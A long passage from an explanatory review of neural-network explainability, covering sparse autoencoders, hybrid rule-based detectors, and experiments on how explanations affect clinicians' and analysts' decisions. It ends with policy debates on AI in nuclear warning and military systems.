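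Sparse autoencoders try to unpack these patterns. Let *a* be the activity of a layer for one image. The autoencoder is a second, small network that turns *a* into a long list of feature strengths *s*, none of them negative, and then rebuilds *a* as a sum of fixed patterns weighted by *s*. Training minimises

‖*a* − rebuilt *a*‖² + λ Σ *s*ⱼ

so the program gets the activity right while using as little feature strength as possible. Researchers then look at the images that activate each feature and try to name it.

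Suppose a launcher detector has two units and three features: wheels with the pattern (1, 0), a missile canister with (0, 1), and concrete with (0.7, 0.7). An activity of (1.4, 1.4) can be rebuilt perfectly as either "wheels 1.4, canister 1.4" or "concrete 2". The total strengths are 2.8 and 2, so a penalty on total strength makes training favour "concrete". That reading is right if the image shows an empty pad but wrong if it shows a launcher. The penalty favours short descriptions, but the features the network actually uses may not give the shortest one.

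Researchers have begun to use the method on medical images. Ahmed Abdulaal and colleagues (2024) applied it to a network that encodes chest X-rays, had a language model describe the resulting features, and generated radiology reports from the active ones. Krishna Kanth Nakka (2025) applied it to a network for mammograms. The features most active for a concept such as "mass" often lined up with the regions experts had marked. Other features pointed to confounders that influenced the network's predictions, and an engineer would want to test these leads.

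A readable name doesn't prove that a feature matters, or even that the network learned it. Thomas Heap and colleagues (2025) trained sparse autoencoders on language models with random weights, and the features scored about as well on an automatic rating of interpretability as those from trained models. Adebayo and colleagues found the same problem with heat maps. The remedy is again to intervene on the feature and see whether the output changes. Even features that pass this test can be part of several conflicting explanations, as Méloux and colleagues found in tiny networks.

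Neel Nanda, who leads mechanistic interpretability at Google DeepMind, told Robert Wiblin in July 2025 that the field's most ambitious goal, a deep and reliable understanding of a whole model, is probably dead, but that partial understanding is still valuable. He was talking about frontier language models, so his doubt applies only partly to narrow systems such as pneumonia detectors, which are far smaller.

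His experience with sparse autoencoders may carry over better. His team found them worse than simple probes at detecting a concept the researchers already had in mind. A probe is a weighted sum of a model's internal activity, fitted to labelled examples. An engineer who suspects the portable machine should therefore start with a probe or blank out the marks. Sparse autoencoders are more promising when nobody yet has a specific concept to test for.

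### Detectors built partly from existing knowledge

The methods described so far all start with a network that learned nearly everything from examples. Engineers can instead build what they already know into the system, so some of the explanation exists before training begins.

Borders, Glenski and colleagues (2021), in *Report on Next-Gen AI for Proliferation Detection Workshop*, explain why specialists in detecting secret nuclear weapons programmes favour adding knowledge to statistical models. The events are rare, the signals are faint, and the detector has to work in places unlike those that supplied its training data. The report distinguishes five ways of adding knowledge: features or structure chosen by experts, simulated data, combinations of standard networks with other kinds of model, logical or physical constraints, and soft labels, which can mark an example as probably but not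 certainly positive. It concludes that purely data-driven methods fail in this field. The American office that funds research on such methods organised the workshop, so this is an informed opinion from people already committed to the approach. It is, however, consistent with the poor performance of radar networks on new terrain.

An example from the workshop shows how a constraint can explain part of a network. A rotating machine hums at a base frequency and at whole multiples of it, called harmonics. An ordinary network layer connects every frequency in a recording to every unit. The workshop's version connects each unit only to one base frequency and its harmonics. With 1,000 frequencies and 1,000 units, this cuts the number of connections from a million to about 7,000. An engineer also knows, without running a test, that each unit in the layer will respond only to its own frequencies in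 any recording. How the later layers combine the units' outputs remains as hard to explain as before.

A system can also identify vehicles entirely by comparing radar images with echoes predicted from physics. The MSTAR collection of radar images is named after a 1990s DARPA and US Air Force programme that developed such a system instead of a neural network. The system started with a possible vehicle type and orientation, used a geometric model of the vehicle to predict the radar echo, compared the prediction with the image, and revised the type or orientation. Such a system can report that an echo fits a certain tank, turned 30 degrees, and can show the predicted echo next to the real one. But someone has to build an accurate model of every vehicle, which few analysts could do for a new foreign launcher. Open hatches, added fuel drums or partial cover also make the real echo differ from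 the prediction.

In logic-based learning, a program learns rules that people can read. One language for such rules is answer set programming, in which people write facts and rules and a solver works out which conclusions hold. The rules can have exceptions, such as "a long vehicle on a pad is a launcher unless it has a fuel hose attached". If a fact about a hose is added later, the solver withdraws the conclusion that the vehicle is a launcher. For a program to learn such rules, engineers give it background knowledge, the forms a rule may take, and labelled examples. The program then searches for the shortest set of rules that fits the examples, usually allowing a few that don't fit.

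King's College London recommends this approach in a text on explainability in defence. It argues that the rules translate accurately into plain English, that a program can learn them from few examples, and that lawyers could examine them in the review that international law requires for new weapons. It gives no test results to support these claims. It also acknowledges that the method learns which outcomes are possible but not how probable they are, so a program may learn that a coin can land heads or tails without learning how often it does each. This is a serious gap for a detector, because an analyst needs to know how often alarms of a given kind are correct.

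Rules also need facts such as "long" and "on a pad", but a radar image contains only pixels, so most designs first use a neural network to extract these facts from the image. Daniel Cunnington and colleagues (2023) used neural networks to recognise pictures such as playing cards, and a logic-based program to learn rules from sequences of these pictures. When they switched to pictures unlike those in the networks' training data, the networks made confident mistakes. The program still learned more accurate rules from fewer examples than decision trees or purely neural methods did. However, card games have clear rules, and nobody knows whether launcher sites do.

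In 2022, DARPA announced Assured Neuro Symbolic Learning and Reasoning, a programme to develop such combinations for autonomous military systems, with evidence that they behave as intended. United Nations University's *From Black Box to Watchtower* (2026), an opinion piece by Tshilidzi Marwala, also calls for hybrids in forecasting armed conflict, with a complex model identifying the risk and readable rules explaining it. That arrangement is open to Rudin's objection that readers can't tell when such an explanation disagrees with the model. In Cunnington's design, by contrast, the rules themselves produce the answer.

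A hybrid system that applies rules to a neural network's outputs can explain how it applied the rules, but not how the network produced those outputs. Suppose a rule reports a missile unit if the image shows a launcher and at least two support trucks within 200 metres. The trace might read: launcher, 0.93; trucks, 0.88 and 0.81; distances, 60 and 140 metres; report. An analyst can check every step and may well notice that the network has labelled a barn as a truck. But the trace doesn't show why the first object scored 0.93 as a launcher, and that score is as hard to explain as the output of any other network.

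The names in the trace can also be false. Emanuele Marconato and colleagues (2023) study hybrids that learn their concepts only from the final answers. Suppose a driving system has the rule "stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light", and its training data record only whether the driver stopped. A network that calls every pedestrian a red light, and every red light a pedestrian, makes no errors in training. Its explanations are always wrong, and they would do harm once someone reused the concepts in another rule. Labelling the concepts in some of the images usually exposes the swap. For the missile unit, that means marking individual launchers and trucks, which is slower than marking whole scenes and requires an analyst who can tell the two apart.

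### Guarantee, scale and readability

The methods differ most in what they can promise about inputs that nobody has tested.

| Method | Guarantee | Largest demonstration | What a person can read |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal explanation | Proof that the output holds over a stated range | 17.2 million parameters, on images of about 1,000 pixels | A short rule for tables; hundreds of pixels for images |
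| Smooth training | Proof for Lipschitz bounds, within a tiny distance; none for adversarial training | Photographs of ordinary size, with a heavy loss of accuracy | Nothing by itself, but clearer and steadier heat maps |
| Features and circuits | None beyond the interventions that researchers have tried | Parts of large image networks | Named features, some of them misleading |
| Knowledge and hybrids | Exact for written rules and built-in constraints; none for learned perception | Networks of any size, but mostly simple rules in tests | Everything after the perception step |

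A lender or hospital whose model uses tabular data could use formal explanations now, since the proofs are feasible for moderately sized models and the resulting explanations are short. Nothing comparable exists for the pneumonia detector. Its developers could use a sparse autoencoder to search for suspicious features, then remove or add whatever each feature seems to represent in the images. This would give them measured error rates rather than proofs.

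For a launcher detector, a hybrid would probably help analysts most, because its rules about trucks and distances use terms they already know. The perception step would still need a tested statement like the one the engineers produced for concrete pads. With little extra work, the engineers could also prove properties of the rules, for example that no combination of truck scores can trigger a report when the launcher score is below 0.5. Such a proof covers every image, even from new terrain, because it depends only on the scores that the network passes to the rules, but it can't establish that those scores are right.

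## Whether explanations improve the decisions of people who use detectors

The engineers' statement about concrete pads is useful only if analysts judge alarms better after reading it. Faithfulness tests can't show that, because they involve only the detector. Experiments with people measure up to three outcomes: whether users understand the system better, trust it more, and make better decisions.

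An explanation can improve people's understanding of a system, their trust in it, or their decisions without improving the other two. Researchers often measure understanding by asking people to predict the system's output, and trust by asking them to rate it. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (2026), a systematic review, describes a survey in which 97 clinicians rated heat maps as easy to understand and trustworthy. These ratings don't measure whether the maps would improve a diagnosis. The review also describes an experiment in which 118 people each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals did best on understanding, trust and satisfaction, but the participants were not medical experts.

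More trust is an improvement only if the system deserves it. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when it is wrong. People can also make the opposite mistake and reject advice that is right. Appropriate reliance means accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. An average can hide how well people do this:

accuracy = *p* · *a* + (1 − *p*) · *b*

An explanation that makes people accept all advice more readily raises their accuracy when the advice is right and lowers it when the advice is wrong. If most of the advice in an experiment is right, average accuracy goes up and the explanation looks helpful.

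*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* (2024) tested only correct advice, so an explanation that just made people more compliant would have produced the same improvement. The researchers acknowledge that wrong advice could impair performance and recommend testing this.

### Chest X-rays with right and wrong advice

In 2022, an American team tested two kinds of explanation on 220 physicians, most of them still in training. Each physician read eight chest X-rays with advice from a supposed AI system, and the advice was wrong in two of the eight cases. Some physicians saw boxes around the regions that had supposedly led to the diagnosis. Others saw a typical X-ray of the suggested disease to compare with the patient's.

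| Explanation | Accuracy when advice was right | Accuracy when advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Boxes on the image | 92.8% | 23.6% |
| Typical X-ray for comparison | 85.3% | 26.1% |

The difference in the first column is statistically significant, but the difference in the second could be due to chance. Physicians who saw boxes spent less time on the advice and agreed with it more quickly, whether or not it was right. They did not rate the advice as significantly more useful, so the boxes seem to have influenced them without their noticing.

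Six of the eight pieces of advice were right, so these figures give an overall accuracy of 75.5% with boxes and 70.5% with typical X-rays. If both differences are real, typical X-rays would give the higher accuracy once less than a quarter of the advice was right. That is normal when targets are rare, and in the launcher example fewer than one alarm in a hundred was correct.

Radiologists made all the explanations by hand, so the experiment tested how people respond to a style of explanation rather than to a faithful account of a network. The experiment also had no group that saw advice without an explanation.

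Sarah Jabbour and colleagues (2023) recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. They read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, along with their X-rays and laboratory results, and judged whether each had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. Without AI, 73% of their judgements were correct. For six more patients, about half of the participants saw a model's ratings with a heat map, and the others saw only the ratings.

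*Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, by Malcom and Smith, describes a study in which some models were reasonably accurate and researchers had deliberately trained others to be biased, for instance to rate pneumonia as very likely in anyone aged 80 or older. The heat maps for the biased models highlighted irrelevant information, such as low bone density in these patients.

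| Model | Change in accuracy without heat maps | Change in accuracy with heat maps |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The maps recovered only about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased advice, which was not a significant improvement. According to The Hospitalist, most of the loss without explanations came from clinicians diagnosing diseases that patients didn't have, and the explanations did little to prevent these misdiagnoses. Jabbour told the magazine that the team had made the maps obvious and was surprised that clinicians still relied on the biased models.

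These heat maps gave clinicians a warning that they had to interpret themselves. A map that highlights bone doesn't show that the model is using the patient's age. A clinician could reasonably take it for a badly drawn map of the lungs and keep trusting the diagnosis. The participants were younger than average for their profession and answered an online survey, so doctors on a ward might behave differently.

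### Seeing the model's weights

A heat map gives only a hint about one output, but a readable model of the kind Rudin recommends shows its whole calculation, which should make its mistakes easier to notice. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested this with 3,800 online workers, who estimated apartment prices using a model that computed a weighted sum. Some workers saw the weights and others saw only the predicted price, and the model used either two features or eight. Within each experiment, everyone judged the same apartments and, with one exception, saw the same predictions, so almost the only difference between the groups was how they saw the model.

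Workers who saw the weights of the two-feature model were the best at predicting its output, so they understood it better. In the first experiment, they also reported slightly more confidence in it than workers with the opaque eight-feature version. But they didn't follow its predictions more closely, although doing so would have helped them because the model was more accurate than they were on ordinary apartments.

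To test whether workers would correct the model's mistakes, the experiment used an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model added $350,000 per bathroom, so its prediction was far too high. Workers who could see the model's weights corrected the price less than workers who could not, even though the weight responsible for the error was on their screens. A repeat of the experiment with prices scaled down to typical American levels gave the same result.

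Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the extra numbers distracted people from the odd apartment. When they added a note saying it was unusual, the disadvantage of seeing the weights essentially disappeared. Workers who saw the weights also corrected the model better in an experiment where they had to estimate every price before seeing the model's estimate. The workers were paid a few dollars for an unfamiliar task, and a loan officer who used the same readable model every day might learn its weaknesses. Still, the experiments show that people can understand a model and miss its errors.

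### Pooled results and the newest experiments

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It expressed each result as Hedges' *g*, roughly the difference between two average performances divided by the standard deviation. By convention, 0.2 is a small effect and 0.8 a large one. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (0.64) but worse than either people alone or AI alone, whichever was better (−0.23). Explanations made no significant difference to either comparison.

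| People with AI, compared with | AI gave an explanation | AI gave no explanation |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 0.62 | 0.65 |
| The better of people alone and AI alone | −0.25 | −0.21 |

An average effect near zero could result from some explanations helping and others harming. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that an explanation's effect depends on factors such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to test this.

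Results did depend on whether people or the AI were better at the task. Vaccaro and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI system was right 73% of the time both at spotting fake hotel reviews and at identifying birds. On the reviews, people were right 55% of the time alone and 69% with the AI's help, which was still less than the AI alone. On birds, they were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to ignore advice.

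The 2026 review of medical imaging describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% when they worked alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% when they also had a heat map. The prediction improved their accuracy significantly, but adding the heat map produced no further significant improvement.

More recent evidence is somewhat more favourable to explanations. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find experiments and extract 1,955 results from 420 papers. People gained more from AI in experiments where it gave an explanation (p = 0.002). But those experiments may also differ from the rest in other ways, and the researchers treat the finding as a hypothesis to test. They do not highlight a similar link between explanations and whether people with AI outperform the better of the person or the AI working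 alone.

It is also doubtful that the finding applies to detectors, because the 2026 analysis includes only generative AI and excludes simple predictive models. A chatbot's explanation can contain facts the user didn't know, such as which other diseases cause the same shadow on a scan, whereas a detector's heat map can only highlight part of an image the user already has.

The best recent experiment on explanations in radiology, reported in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), has the same limitation. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 published cases, each with a short description and at least one scan. A control group worked alone. The others received advice from GPT-4 in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief reasons, or a diagnosis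 with step-by-step reasoning.

Radiologists who saw the model's reasoning were right 12.2 percentage points more often than the control group and 7.2 points more often than those who saw little or no explanation. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that explaining the reasoning helps physicians identify and correct the model's errors, but their data on wrong advice don't support this well. Radiologists followed a wrong diagnosis 30.4% of the time when it came with reasoning, and 25.0% or 30.6% of the time when it came with little or no explanation (depending on whether the little explanation given was correct). When the model gave a list of diagnoses, they followed a wrong first choice at least 63% of the time.

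Some of the benefit probably came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 for its reasoning raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, which could by itself have raised the radiologists' accuracy by up to 5 points. Spitzer and colleagues tried to account for this in two ways. Reasoning still had an advantage in a statistical model that controlled for whether the advice was right. But the advantage was no longer significant when they kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or wrong. They point out that this also removed the cases in which the form of advice could make the most difference.

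An explanation that adds medical content may help a radiologist, but it is not a reliable way to expose wrong advice. Experiments so far give little reason to expect that heat maps, the most common kind of explanation for image detectors, will improve decisions.

### Aircraft identification and simulated nuclear crises

Experiments on military tasks have mostly studied automation bias itself. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn (2024) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries, who identified aircraft as friendly or hostile and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI system. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Those with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and overreliance levelled off among those who knew more. The participants were members of the public, but the result suggests a short introduction to AI could make new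 operators more prone to automation bias.

In the undergraduate thesis *AI-nuclear integration*, Tao put 113 people in a position like Petrov's in 1983. They read about five invented crises between the United States and North Korea, each with 25 early-warning indicators, and had 105 seconds to estimate the risk and decide whether to launch a nuclear strike first. Two of the three groups also saw a risk assessment that supposedly came from an AI system. The first four crises let participants learn how reliable the system was. In the fifth, the indicators did not look alarming, but the system gave a 67% chance of a North Korean launch and recommended a strike.

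| Group | Participants who launched in the fifth crisis |
|---|---|
| No AI system | 8.8% |
| AI system that had been reliable so far | 31.4% |
| AI system that had made one obvious error | 9.1% |

The percentages and the total of 113 participants imply small groups, with 3 launches among 34 people, 11 among 35 and 4 among 44. Most participants (68%) reported no significant relevant expertise, and real commanders would presumably be far more reluctant to launch. No group received human advice, and people might have followed a trusted colleague just as readily.

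The result is still troubling because the participants had everything they needed to check the AI system's advice, which supposedly rested on 25 indicators they could read themselves. Seeing the system fail once made the group about as cautious as people without it. That caution could reflect appropriate reliance or general distrust. The last crisis doesn't show which, because it didn't test whether this group would accept a sound warning.

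Neither experiment compared advice with an explanation to advice without one, so the evidence on explanations comes mainly from medicine and online tasks. Users in those settings have more time than a missile crew, and no adversary is trying to deceive them.

### Why a true explanation may not help

An explanation takes time to read and interpret, and some users have very little. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute. The ICRC warns that militaries want AI to make decisions faster, in some cases cutting them from hours to minutes, which can prevent people from considering other information. It recommends preserving time for deliberation, and notes that armed forces already recognise that slowing down can reduce civilian casualties.

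Even when people have time to read an explanation, they may not look at it when they need it. *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024) describes an experiment in which intensive-care physicians examined mannequins representing six patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. They prescribed fluids and drugs to raise blood pressure, with safe or unsafe advice from an AI system. The physicians gave more attention to the advice when it was unsafe, but no more attention to the explanation next to it.

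Other users can read the explanation but can't check it independently. A heat map may show that a launcher detector responded to the long shape at the edge of a forest. If the analyst can't tell whether that shape is a launcher or a fuel truck, the map doesn't help them decide. The ICRC adds that one system may merge several analyses that people used to do separately, until the user's only choice is whether to trust the result. Approval can then become a "rubber stamp". The ICRC therefore recommends that users be able to cross-check an output against another source of information.

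The mere presence of an explanation can persuade people. Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) found that explanations containing no real information produced about as much trust as real ones. In experiments by Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021), online workers judged whether reviews were positive and answered questions from a law-school admission test with help from an AI. Explanations made them more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong. Workers who saw explanations did no better overall than those who saw only the AI's confidence.

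A faithful explanation can also lead users to accept more wrong advice. If a true heat map and an empty one both make the advice look well founded, both will have this effect, unless the content of the true map gives users a reason to reject the advice.

### Advice that is cheap to check

Explanations help when they make the advice much easier to check. Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this in five maze experiments with 731 participants. An AI system suggested which exit a maze led to, and some participants also saw the suggested route marked. In hard mazes, participants who saw the route accepted fewer wrong answers, because tracing a marked route is much quicker than finding one. In easy mazes, the marked route made little difference because people could solve the maze themselves.

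Explanations helped people in the maze tasks but did little for the clinicians in Jabbour's experiment. This may be because anyone can see when a route runs into a wall, while a heat map gives no such obvious sign that a diagnosis is wrong. The two groups also differed in many other ways.

Some explanations of detectors are closer to those in the maze example. In one experiment covered by the 2024 meta-analysis, an AI assessed patients in rehabilitation. Physical therapists reviewed an analysis of each patient and gave feedback on its features, and the AI then produced a new assessment. The new assessments were right 93% of the time, compared with 75% for therapists alone and 87% for the AI alone. As in a concept bottleneck model, the therapists could check each feature against what they knew of the patient, and their corrections changed the output. This is only one experiment, but it shows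 how people can contribute knowledge the AI lacks without having to accept or reject its whole answer.

The apartment experiments suggest two easier steps. Users can record their own judgement before they see the advice, and the system can flag unusual inputs. Radiologists could record their judgement for every X-ray, though this would take some extra time. Flagging unusual inputs is harder for image detectors, because common uncertainty measures often miss unfamiliar objects.

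The statement about concrete pads should also be easy to use. An analyst can usually see whether an object stands on concrete, and doesn't need to understand the detector to know that an alarm there needs more evidence. A long list of such warnings would be less useful, since the analyst would have to remember and check every one.

A military unit could test the statement before relying on it by having some analysts judge a set of alarms with the statement and others judge the same set without it. The set would contain roughly the same proportion of false alarms as analysts see in the field. The testers should report accuracy on true and false alarms separately. Otherwise they could not tell whether the statement had helped analysts reject empty pads or had only made them more inclined to reject any alarm on concrete, including those for real launchers.

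## Whether high-stakes use should depend on explainability

Even if a test shows that analysts benefit from the statement about concrete pads, they will still have only a partial explanation of the detector. Someone has to decide whether that is enough, and the answer might be different for ordering a second satellite pass than for issuing a nuclear alert.

### A moratorium that might never end

In a 2023 commentary for the European Leadership Network, a security think tank, Alice Saltini calls on nuclear-armed states to keep neural networks out of critical nuclear command systems "until the technology is fully explainable". She opens with an imagined war over Taiwan in 2029. An American deep-learning system was trained on simulated data and has been right about every test launch so far. It now reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. The operator has no time to check, and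 the United States launches a counterattack. The alarm turns out to be false, and nobody can establish what caused it.

Saltini argues that leaders need warnings whose reasons someone can check, and that neural networks don't provide them. The networks can also give wrong answers with high confidence, adversaries can tamper with their training data, and real data are scarce. Because a mistake could start a nuclear war, she wants states to wait before using them.

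Nobody is likely to fully explain a network that works from raw sensor data, because the explanation would probably be too long to grasp. A ban on using such networks until they can be fully explained would therefore probably be permanent. That could still be the right policy. States already have warning systems that work without neural networks, and a modest gain in accuracy may not justify adding a new way to start a war by mistake. But a government would have to defend the ban as permanent and accept the faults of the older systems indefinitely. Saltini herself writes that rule-based systems do badly in unpredictable situations, and the Soviet false alarm of 1983 came from software that long predated deep learning.

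Her closing paragraph is less strict. The moratorium could end once states have robust criteria for deployment, or once interpretability and reliability have improved substantially, so states could meet the first condition without any progress on explanation. Later that year, Saltini's *AI and nuclear command, control and communications* (2023), which drew on confidential talks among experts from the five recognised nuclear-weapon states, limited the moratorium to "high-risk" models, which a scoring system would identify. The report's main concern is large general-purpose models. A small network that detects rocket plumes in infrared images might receive a lower score, and for lower-scoring models the report proposes only talks on keeping humans in control.

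Saltini cites as a precedent the American moratorium on nuclear tests in 1992, which led to more computer simulation and made it easier for the United States to support a treaty banning tests. However, other countries can detect an underground explosion with seismometers but can't see what software a warning centre runs. A state that suspected its rivals of cheating would be tempted to cheat too. Supporters could reply that keeping an unreliable network out protects a state from its own false alarms, whatever its rivals do.

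A narrower restriction might achieve much of what she wants. American warning officers look for evidence from two kinds of sensor that rely on different physics, in practice infrared satellites and ground radars, before they treat an attack as confirmed. A government could let a network draw attention to an event but not let it supply either of the two confirmations or cancel an alarm from the existing system. An unexplained error could then neither confirm a false attack nor hide a real one. Frequent false alerts would still tire the crew, and an alert may influence how they read the other evidence.

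### More time to decide

Rautenbach sees the same flaws in neural networks but doubts that engineers can remove them, since opacity may be inherent in machine learning. He also thinks states will almost certainly put some AI into nuclear command. He therefore looks to nuclear posture, training and confidence-building measures between states, and rejects both a complete ban and reliance on better technology.

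Giving up launch on warning, the policy of keeping missiles ready to fire before the first incoming warhead lands, would help the most. Leaders could wait for more evidence, and they would know an alarm was false when nothing landed. In Saltini's story, the United States would not have launched. Waiting protects against false alarms from a network, a written rule or a broken chip, without anyone having to know the cause. Rautenbach also discusses Podvig's milder proposal to keep missiles off alert most of the time, and cites research finding that half of all false alarms occurred in periods of low tension.

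But Rautenbach applies political feasibility unevenly. He dismisses a ban on AI in nuclear command because states won't accept it, yet concedes that a change of posture has very little chance in the current climate. A change of posture also carries a risk that a ban on networks does not, because a state that waits could lose its land-based missiles in a real attack. This risk is smaller for states with missiles on submarines.

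Rautenbach contrasts Petrov with the Patriot units of 2003, which had a culture of trusting the system without question. He wants training to teach operators what a system cannot do and to keep a healthy doubt about it. But a crew that has learned to doubt every alarm will also doubt a true one. How much doubt is healthy depends on how often alarms are correct, which a hospital can measure but a nuclear warning centre cannot.

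His organisational model is SUBSAFE, the US Navy's quality-control programme for submarines. Between 1915 and 1963, the navy lost an average of one submarine every three years to non-combat causes. Since the programme began in 1963, it has not lost a SUBSAFE-certified submarine. Inspectors can compare a weld with a specification, but nobody can write one for a single weight in a neural network. Engineers could still copy the programme's habits, such as recording every version and repeating the tests after every change.

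### Soldiers as handlers

Nathan Wood (2024), in *Explainable AI in the military domain*, asks who would use an explanation. Many autonomous weapons, such as missiles that home in on radar transmitters, contain no AI. Where a weapon uses an opaque network, Wood agrees that explanations help engineers to design and repair it. But if the weapon operates without supervision, nobody can read an explanation during the mission. A soldier who supervises it may have only seconds to read one. A short explanation will leave out factors that matter, and a long one will take too much time and technical knowledge to use.

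Wood also worries that commanders could treat explainability as a "check box" and give a system to people who have hardly worked with it, just because it explains itself. He would rather have soldiers act as handlers, like those who work with combat dogs. Wood can distinguish six kinds of sniffing in his dog, Buddy. He knows, for instance, whether Buddy has found food or is only hoping for some, and when to put him on the leash. He can't read the dog's mind, or put into words all the signs he relies on. A soldier who had trained with one system from the start would similarly learn when it was likely to misbehave.

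One of Wood's examples is Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Wood blames overconfidence and poor teamwork rather than opacity, and the details support him. The navy's investigation found that the ship's recorded data correctly showed the airliner climbing. Crew members misread the information under stress and reported that the airliner was descending.

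The comparison with dogs fails in unfamiliar situations. Wood concedes that training can't cover every scenario from every angle and in all weather. A dog in strange surroundings often looks unsettled, but a network can give an unfamiliar object a confident score with no outward sign of trouble. A handler's experience with a network can also become outdated as soon as someone retrains it. No crew can learn from experience how its warning system behaves in a real nuclear attack.

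Explanations can also help soldiers before a mission. Salmanowitz (2018), in *Explainable AI and the Legality of Autonomous Weapon Systems*, imagines operators who run a weapon in simulations, study its explanations and then decide which tasks to give it. If the weapon later attacked civilians, investigators could trace responsibility to the person who made that decision. Wood objects, correctly, that a list of everything that might affect the weapon in the field would be too long to use. But the warning about concrete pads takes one sentence, and a commander could act on it weeks before an operation. Wood's case against explanations is strongest for those that appear on a screen during a fight.

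In *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box*, Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), who work for the Dutch military, want armed forces to know much more about the systems they buy. They suggest that companies keep their systems secret from the market but open them to trusted government partners under contract. This is compatible with Wood's view, since the people examining them would be specialists. Lindelauf and Meerveld also report that the explainability of object detectors often gets worse when the data shift. If so, explanations may become unreliable in the same unfamiliar conditions where a handler's experience no longer applies, and the unit would need to run new tests in those conditions.

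### Drugs that work for unknown reasons

Alex John London, a philosopher at Carnegie Mellon University, argued in 2019 against a general requirement that medical AI be explainable. Doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century before anyone understood how it relieves pain, and they still aren't sure why lithium stabilises mood. Experienced doctors also make many judgements they can't fully explain.

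Treatments based on convincing explanations have harmed patients. Surgeons long removed as much breast tissue as possible, believing this would stop cancer from returning, until trials disproved the theory. In another trial, researchers gave beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer, hoping to protect them. They stopped the trial early because these people developed more cancer and died more often than those who did not take the supplements.

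London therefore puts accuracy first. He wants developers to state exactly what a system is for, test it on several datasets, compare it with standard care in trials, and keep checking it in use. He calls a blanket preference for simpler models "a lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that their benefits make up for missed diagnoses.

He also reads Caruana's asthma example differently. He thinks the model is accurate about patients who receive standard care, and that hospitals should not use it for decisions nobody has tested it on. This is a good rule, but someone has to notice that a new use differs from the tested one. Caruana's colleagues noticed because a readable model had shown them the pattern.

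The analogy with drugs is weakest when a detector moves to a new place. Aspirin is the same molecule in every hospital, and patients' bodies are broadly alike, so a good trial in one country is decent evidence for another. But a detector's accuracy can change from one hospital to the next. London's tests on several sets of data would catch some of these changes. However, testers can only choose conditions they have thought of, and the ICRC warns that learned systems are prone to errors that nobody could have anticipated in testing. Explanations can suggest new conditions to test, as they did when heat maps highlighted the letters on X-rays of COVID-19 patients.

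Rare errors are hard to measure even under familiar conditions. Suppose that a warning system produces false alarms at random, at an average rate of *r* per year. The chance of seeing none in *T* years is e^(−*rT*). To be 95% confident that the rate is below one per century, testers need

e^(−*T*/100) ≤ 0.05

which gives *T* ≈ 300 years without a false alarm. They can get there sooner by running the network on recordings from many satellites, but ten satellites that watch the same clouds for a year don't provide ten independent years of evidence. The result would also apply only to conditions like those in the recordings, which for nuclear warning means peacetime.

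London accepts opacity where people can verify a system's accuracy on real cases. They can do this for a pneumonia detector but not for a system that has to recognise a nuclear attack, so his argument does not support using an opaque network to warn of one.

*On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the medical debate, finds the case against black boxes compelling for systems that act autonomously, but not for medical AI as a whole. This distinction makes sense because a doctor who doubts an X-ray reading can order a blood test or a second scan, a safeguard that is lost when the system acts by itself.

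### What official texts require

The main military and civilian texts all require enough understanding for a particular purpose, not a full explanation. They differ on who must provide that understanding and who must receive it. The civilian texts below include the European Union's data protection law (the GDPR), its AI Act, and guidance from its aviation safety agency, EASA.

| Text | Who has to provide it | Who has to understand | What they have to understand |
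|---|---|---|---|
| NATO principle of explainability and traceability (2021) | NATO and its members | Not specified | AI applications, to an appropriate degree |
| US "traceable" principle (2020) | Department of Defense | Relevant personnel | The technology, its development and its operation |
| UK directive JSP 936 (2024) | Defence teams | Relevant individuals | The system and its outputs, to an appropriate degree |
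| ICRC recommendation on decision support | States and developers | Users | Outputs, well enough to challenge them |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The organisation responsible for the automated decision | The affected person | How their data led to the decision |
| AI Act, Article 13 | The system's provider | The organisation using it | Outputs, well enough to use them properly |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The organisation using the system | The affected person | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
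| EASA guidance (2024) | The company seeking approval | Engineers, investigators and users | How the system produces results, in the detail each group needs |
| American, Canadian and British principles for medical devices (2024) | Manufacturers | Doctors, patients and others | Purpose, performance and, if available, logic |

The word "appropriate" in the military texts gives armed forces wide discretion. An armed force could demand a tested statement of a detector's weaknesses or accept a two-hour briefing. The British policy behind JSP 936 states that complete transparency about every system is neither practicable nor desirable. The American principle mainly concerns documentation and methods that others can audit. A neural network with good records could meet much of that principle even if nobody could explain why it flagged a particular truck.

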